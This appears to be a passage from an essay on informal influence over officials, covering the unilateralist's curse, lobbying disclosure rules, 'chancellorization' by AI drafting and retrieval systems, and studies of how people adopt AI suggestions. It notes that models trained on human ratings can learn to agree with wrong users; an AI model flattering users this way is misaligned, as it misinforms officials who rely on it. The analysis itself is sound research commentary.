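A better measure is how many bad drafts an official catches. Suppose a minister receives 100 drafts, 20 of which contain a serious flaw. If she reads 30% of the drafts closely and notices 80% of the flaws in those she reads, she will catch about five flawed drafts (20 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 4.8) and sign the other 15. Her authority gave no protection against those 15, even though she had the right to reject them and voters may eventually hold her responsible for the results.

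The reply therefore works to the extent that officials check what advisers tell them. The senator who asked each interest group who disagreed with it, and why, used a sensible check that took little effort, since the groups themselves had to name their critics. An official who relies on one trusted source and has no time to consult another gives the public much weaker protection, even if the source is excellent.

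### The unilateralist's curse

Some people can act without an official's agreement, such as a scientist who publishes a dangerous method or an employee who leaks a document. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people can each take such a step alone, somebody is likely to take it even if it is a bad idea and all of them care only about the common good.

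In their model, N people each estimate the value of a step whose true value is negative. Their errors are independent, and each person has a probability p of wrongly concluding that the step is worthwhile. The probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. One overly optimistic person is enough, even if the other nine are careful, because the most favourable estimate determines whether anyone acts. The estimates need not be biased on average. If the true value of acting is −1 and people's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of acting wrongly. With four such people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

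Bostrom and colleagues mention *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the design because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They thought only four governments had known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. The magazine did not need any of those governments to agree. Leaks, the release of an AI model's weights and a donor's funding of an attack on a candidate are similar, because one person or organisation can go ahead even if everyone else in a similar position holds back.

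Most of the informal influence in the atomic and AI cases is different. Einstein's letter, ARC Evals' template and the bill that ControlAI drafted for Alex Sobel could have no effect until someone with authority adopted them. Similarly, only the British government could start a British bomb project, but the paper overlooks this when it says that the physicist Joseph Rotblat unilaterally triggered the project in 1939 by confiding in colleagues about the possibility of a chain reaction.

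Requiring an official's consent reduces the danger if the official exercises independent judgement. Suppose the same ten people can only propose the harmful step to a minister, who would wrongly approve it with probability 0.3. The chance that it happens falls from 0.65 to 0.65 × 0.3, or about 0.20. If the minister signs whatever she receives, the chance is 0.65 again. If each of the ten can instead approach a different government, and each government would independently make that mistake with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one adopts the step is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 0.26.

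The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one of several people can block something good. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can do this with a veto. A president's advisers have no veto, but a president who drops an order whenever one of ten trusted friends objects gives each of them something close to one.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so. They might share their information first, demand a higher expected benefit as the number of potential actors grows, or accept a group's decision even if they still disagree with it. In the example of ten people, a majority vote would approve the harmful step only about once in 7,000 cases. The biologists who paused their experiments before the Asilomar meeting showed similar restraint.

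A vote helps much less when people share the same mistake. If all ten base their opinion on one study that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that somebody acts mistakenly is 10%, rather than the 65% it would be if their errors were independent, but a vote also goes wrong 10% of the time. People who work on AI risk often read the same papers and take money from the same funders, so both of their chances of error are probably between those for independent errors and those for a fully shared one.

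A vote among the people able to act may also leave out everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favour a step that almost all of the millions of people affected oppose. Their principle of conformity could prevent an unusually optimistic person from acting alone, but advisers who agree with one another can still override the public.

The best-known objection to the principle is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to them presumably thought he should not, and under the principle he should have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes up the admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters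 better than their failures. They also suggest that earlier societies punished dissent so heavily that a tendency to act alone brought them closer to the right amount of dissent. Both replies are plausible, but a potential whistleblower cannot learn from either whether her own institution has too much conformity or too little.

### What disclosure rules reach

If hidden influence is objectionable mainly because nobody can contest it, making it public is an obvious remedy. The United States, the EU and Britain all have transparency rules, but these mostly cover paid lobbyists and formal committees.

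The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires people paid by a client or employer to lobby to register if they meet the thresholds for time and contacts that Bertrand and colleagues describe. The Act covers contacts with the president and White House staff, including those about executive orders. But a chief executive who calls the president twice a year will stay below the threshold for time, and an investor whom nobody pays to call is not a lobbyist under the Act. A government adviser speaking in an official capacity is also exempt. Registered lobbyists must report which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted and on what subjects, but not which officials they contacted or what they asked for.

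The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that advise the president or federal agencies. These committees must have a balanced membership, announce their meetings, and open most of their meetings and papers to the public. The Act does not cover individual advisers or groups that advise Congress. In 2005 a federal appeals court considered an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, which critics said had included industry lobbyists. The court ruled that outsiders who take part in a committee of officials do not bring it under the Act unless they have a vote or a veto. This test depends on formal authority, so an outsider could persuade every official on a committee without bringing it under the Act.

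Special government employees are temporary federal staff whom the government expects to need for no more than 130 days a year. They can keep their private jobs, which lets the government use outside experts. Sacks was a special government employee while he was czar. Special government employees may not work on matters that affect their own financial interests unless they get a waiver, and many file financial reports that the public cannot see. These rules cover advisers' finances but do not require any record of their advice.

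The EU Transparency Register covers a wider range of people and organisations, including companies, campaign groups and think tanks that try to influence the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission. Commissioners may meet lobbyists only if they are registered, and must publish those meetings. Groups without commercial interests must disclose their main sources of funding. The register exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, spontaneous meetings, and expertise that an institution specifically requests. It does not cover lobbying of national governments, so CeSIA's conversations with officials in Paris are outside it.

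Britain's statutory register, created by a 2014 law, is the narrowest of the three. It covers consultants who communicate with ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. Staff who lobby for their own company or campaign group do not have to register, and consultants disclose their clients' names but not what they discussed. Government departments separately publish lists of ministers' meetings, which reveal more than the register does.

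The table applies each set of rules to four kinds of influence. The call is to the president of the Commission for the EU and to the prime minister for Britain. Nobody paid the writer to produce the memo.

| Rules | Private call | Fellow paid by an outside funder | Unpaid memo | Model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US Lobbying Disclosure Act** | Rarely, and never the call itself | No | No | Not if the authors publish it for everyone |
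| **Federal Advisory Committee Act** | No | No | Only if an advisory committee receives it | Only if an advisory committee considers it |
| **US rules for special government employees** | No | No, since a full-time year exceeds 130 days | No | No |
| **EU Transparency Register** | A planned meeting, but not a spontaneous call | Perhaps the funder, but not the fellow's advice | Not if the writer acts alone | The organisation and its subject, but not who used the text |
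| **UK lobbying register** | Only the client's name, if a consultant calls | No | No | Only the client's name, if a consultant sends it to a minister |

None of the five rules would reliably expose any of the four. Some are visible because the organisations chose to publish information. The Horizon Institute publishes profiles of its fellows, and ARC Evals put its template on its website. A less open funder or drafter could stay hidden without breaking any of the rules.

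Disclosure can also shift influence to channels that the rules do not cover. Suppose a ministry receives 40 letters and 60 telephone calls about a bill, and a new law makes it publish the letters. Half of the letter writers decide to telephone instead, so the ministry now receives 20 letters and 80 calls. A reader of the published record would conclude that lobbying had halved, although the ministry still had 100 contacts and the public could see a smaller share of them.

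Something like this may have happened in Washington. In 2009 President Barack Obama restricted the jobs that recently registered lobbyists could take in his administration, which gave people a reason not to register. The number of registered lobbyists fell over the following years, and critics suspected that many had merely reduced their reported hours or changed their titles. But the number had begun to fall before Obama took office, after Congress tightened the reporting rules in 2007, and the recession may have contributed. It is therefore uncertain how much of the fall was due to avoidance.

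Disclosure rules that put the duty on officials are harder to evade than rules that depend on who counts as a lobbyist. If a president had to log every outside conversation about a pending order, the rule would apply regardless of the caller's pay, hours or title. A president could still omit a call, and outsiders would find that hard to prove.

### AI systems that draft and filter advice

None of these rules was written for software, which can now do much of what an adviser does. An official's staff can use a language model to find relevant documents, summarise them and draft a recommendation. The company that trained the model does not contact the official, so no lobbying register records the company's part in the recommendation.

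Niu uses "chancellorization" for a possible outcome in which the official keeps the formal right to decide, while effective control moves to the layer that writes the first draft and chooses what she reads. This can happen without anyone seizing power, as long as checking a draft takes more work than signing it. Niu illustrates the process with three episodes from Chinese history, including the Ming secretaries.

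In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse, then punished the officials who said it was a deer. After that, the emperor could not rely on anyone to contradict the chancellor. Niu compares this to training language models on human ratings. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a model can learn to agree with a user who is wrong. The comparison is loose, since no one punishes the model for honesty out of ambition, but an official who asks a model a leading question could end up as misinformed as the emperor.

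Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who carried urgent military messages gradually gained control over which reports the emperor saw first. Today, retrieval systems can similarly determine what a government official sees. A typical system turns the official's question and every stored document into lists of numbers, ranks the documents by how close their numbers are to the question's, and passes the top few to a language model. If a ministry receives 1,000 submissions about an AI bill and the system retrieves 20, the official may never learn what was in the other 980. An objection in unusual words might miss the top 20 every time, even though nobody decided to suppress it.

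*AI Power at Tempo (2026)*, a report from Columbia University, uses the term "anticipatory influence" for the way rankings, queues and default settings narrow people's choices before any formal decision. It places the idea in the tradition of Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes. This influence is a kind of agenda setting, but it can be harder to attribute than a lobbyist's. When an employee uses an AI model to search for information, the model's developer, the contractor who set up the search and the employee who wrote the question all affect the result, and possibly none of them intended it.

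Niu's best modern example, which predates today's language models, is the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits. The algorithm treated dual nationality as one indicator of risk. Officials kept their authority and could in theory review each case, but in practice the algorithm's classification largely settled the outcome, and flagged families found it almost impossible to clear themselves.

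Niu's statistical test is much weaker. In data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, a country was less likely to appear in a public database of AI failures the year after its government put more services online. The main estimate misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a second estimate that meets it is based on six countries. Niu acknowledges that the countries may simply have become safer. Online services are not a measure of how much officials rely on AI, and the database also includes failures by private companies. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether officials have stopped checking drafts.

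*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, even if they could still vote. Human advisers and chancellors, whatever their faults, depended on the same society as everyone else. The argument is a conjecture about the future, and is much less certain than the claim that busy officials sometimes sign drafts they have not checked.

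Niu proposes four safeguards. The system would record which documents it found and left out, so that an auditor could look for a pattern. Officials would have to look at evidence or write down their reasons before approving an important draft. A group independent of the developers would decide whether the system was safe to use. Every recommendation would come with a counterargument. All four take time, and saving time is the main reason for using such a system.

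### How far people adopt AI suggestions

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested how carefully university students check AI-written suggestions. They gave the students eight suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were sound and four contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion adopted 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. Those who also had to justify each decision in writing adopted 41% of the flawed ones and 86% of the sound ones. This supports Niu's second safeguard, but the students who wrote justifications still adopted many flawed suggestions, and many of their justifications were superficial.

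Warnings seem to help less than having to give reasons. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write about political questions and then to edit an AI version until it matched their views. The writers changed the AI text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who did not know which text was which thought the AI versions came from more confident people with more extreme opinions. In a follow-up study, telling writers about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. An official who reads AI-assisted letters from the public could therefore overestimate how strongly people feel.

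AI suggestions can also change what the writer thinks. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about social issues with an assistant that offered biased completions, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings before or after the task did not prevent this. *Reactive Writers (2026)* suggests that this happens because people using such an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating and developing the ones it offers. If a civil servant absorbed an opinion this way while drafting with AI, she would sincerely hold it, which would be a small version of what Lukes called the third dimension of power.

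People follow AI advice only in part, however. In *Do People Follow AI Advice? (2026)*, 400 South Korean employees received either an aggressive or a cautious AI recommendation for their pension savings. The difference between the two groups' final choices was about 37% of the difference between the recommendations, so a gap of 20 percentage points in the recommended allocation to shares would have led to a gap of about 7 points in the final portfolios. The typical person who made changes carried out about half of the recommended adjustment and added others of their own. Two leading AI models also gave substantively different recommendations from identical information, so whoever chooses a ministry's AI model may influence its policies without writing them.

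Following AI advice can also be sensible. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people solved reasoning problems with a chatbot that was sometimes set up to give wrong answers. They were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, consulting the chatbot improves average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Its users also became more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time. An official might reasonably rely on a system that is usually right, but on Pettit's view, accuracy does not make the system answerable to anyone, just as kindness does not make a slave owner answerable.

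None of these studies tested officials deciding on policy. Officials may know their subject better than the participants did and have more to lose from a mistake, but they are short of time and seldom find out quickly whether advice was right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a small payment for correct answers and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. A minister who approves a flawed testing rule may wait years for comparable feedback. A government could provide faster feedback by planting errors in practice briefings and telling its staff afterwards how many they missed.
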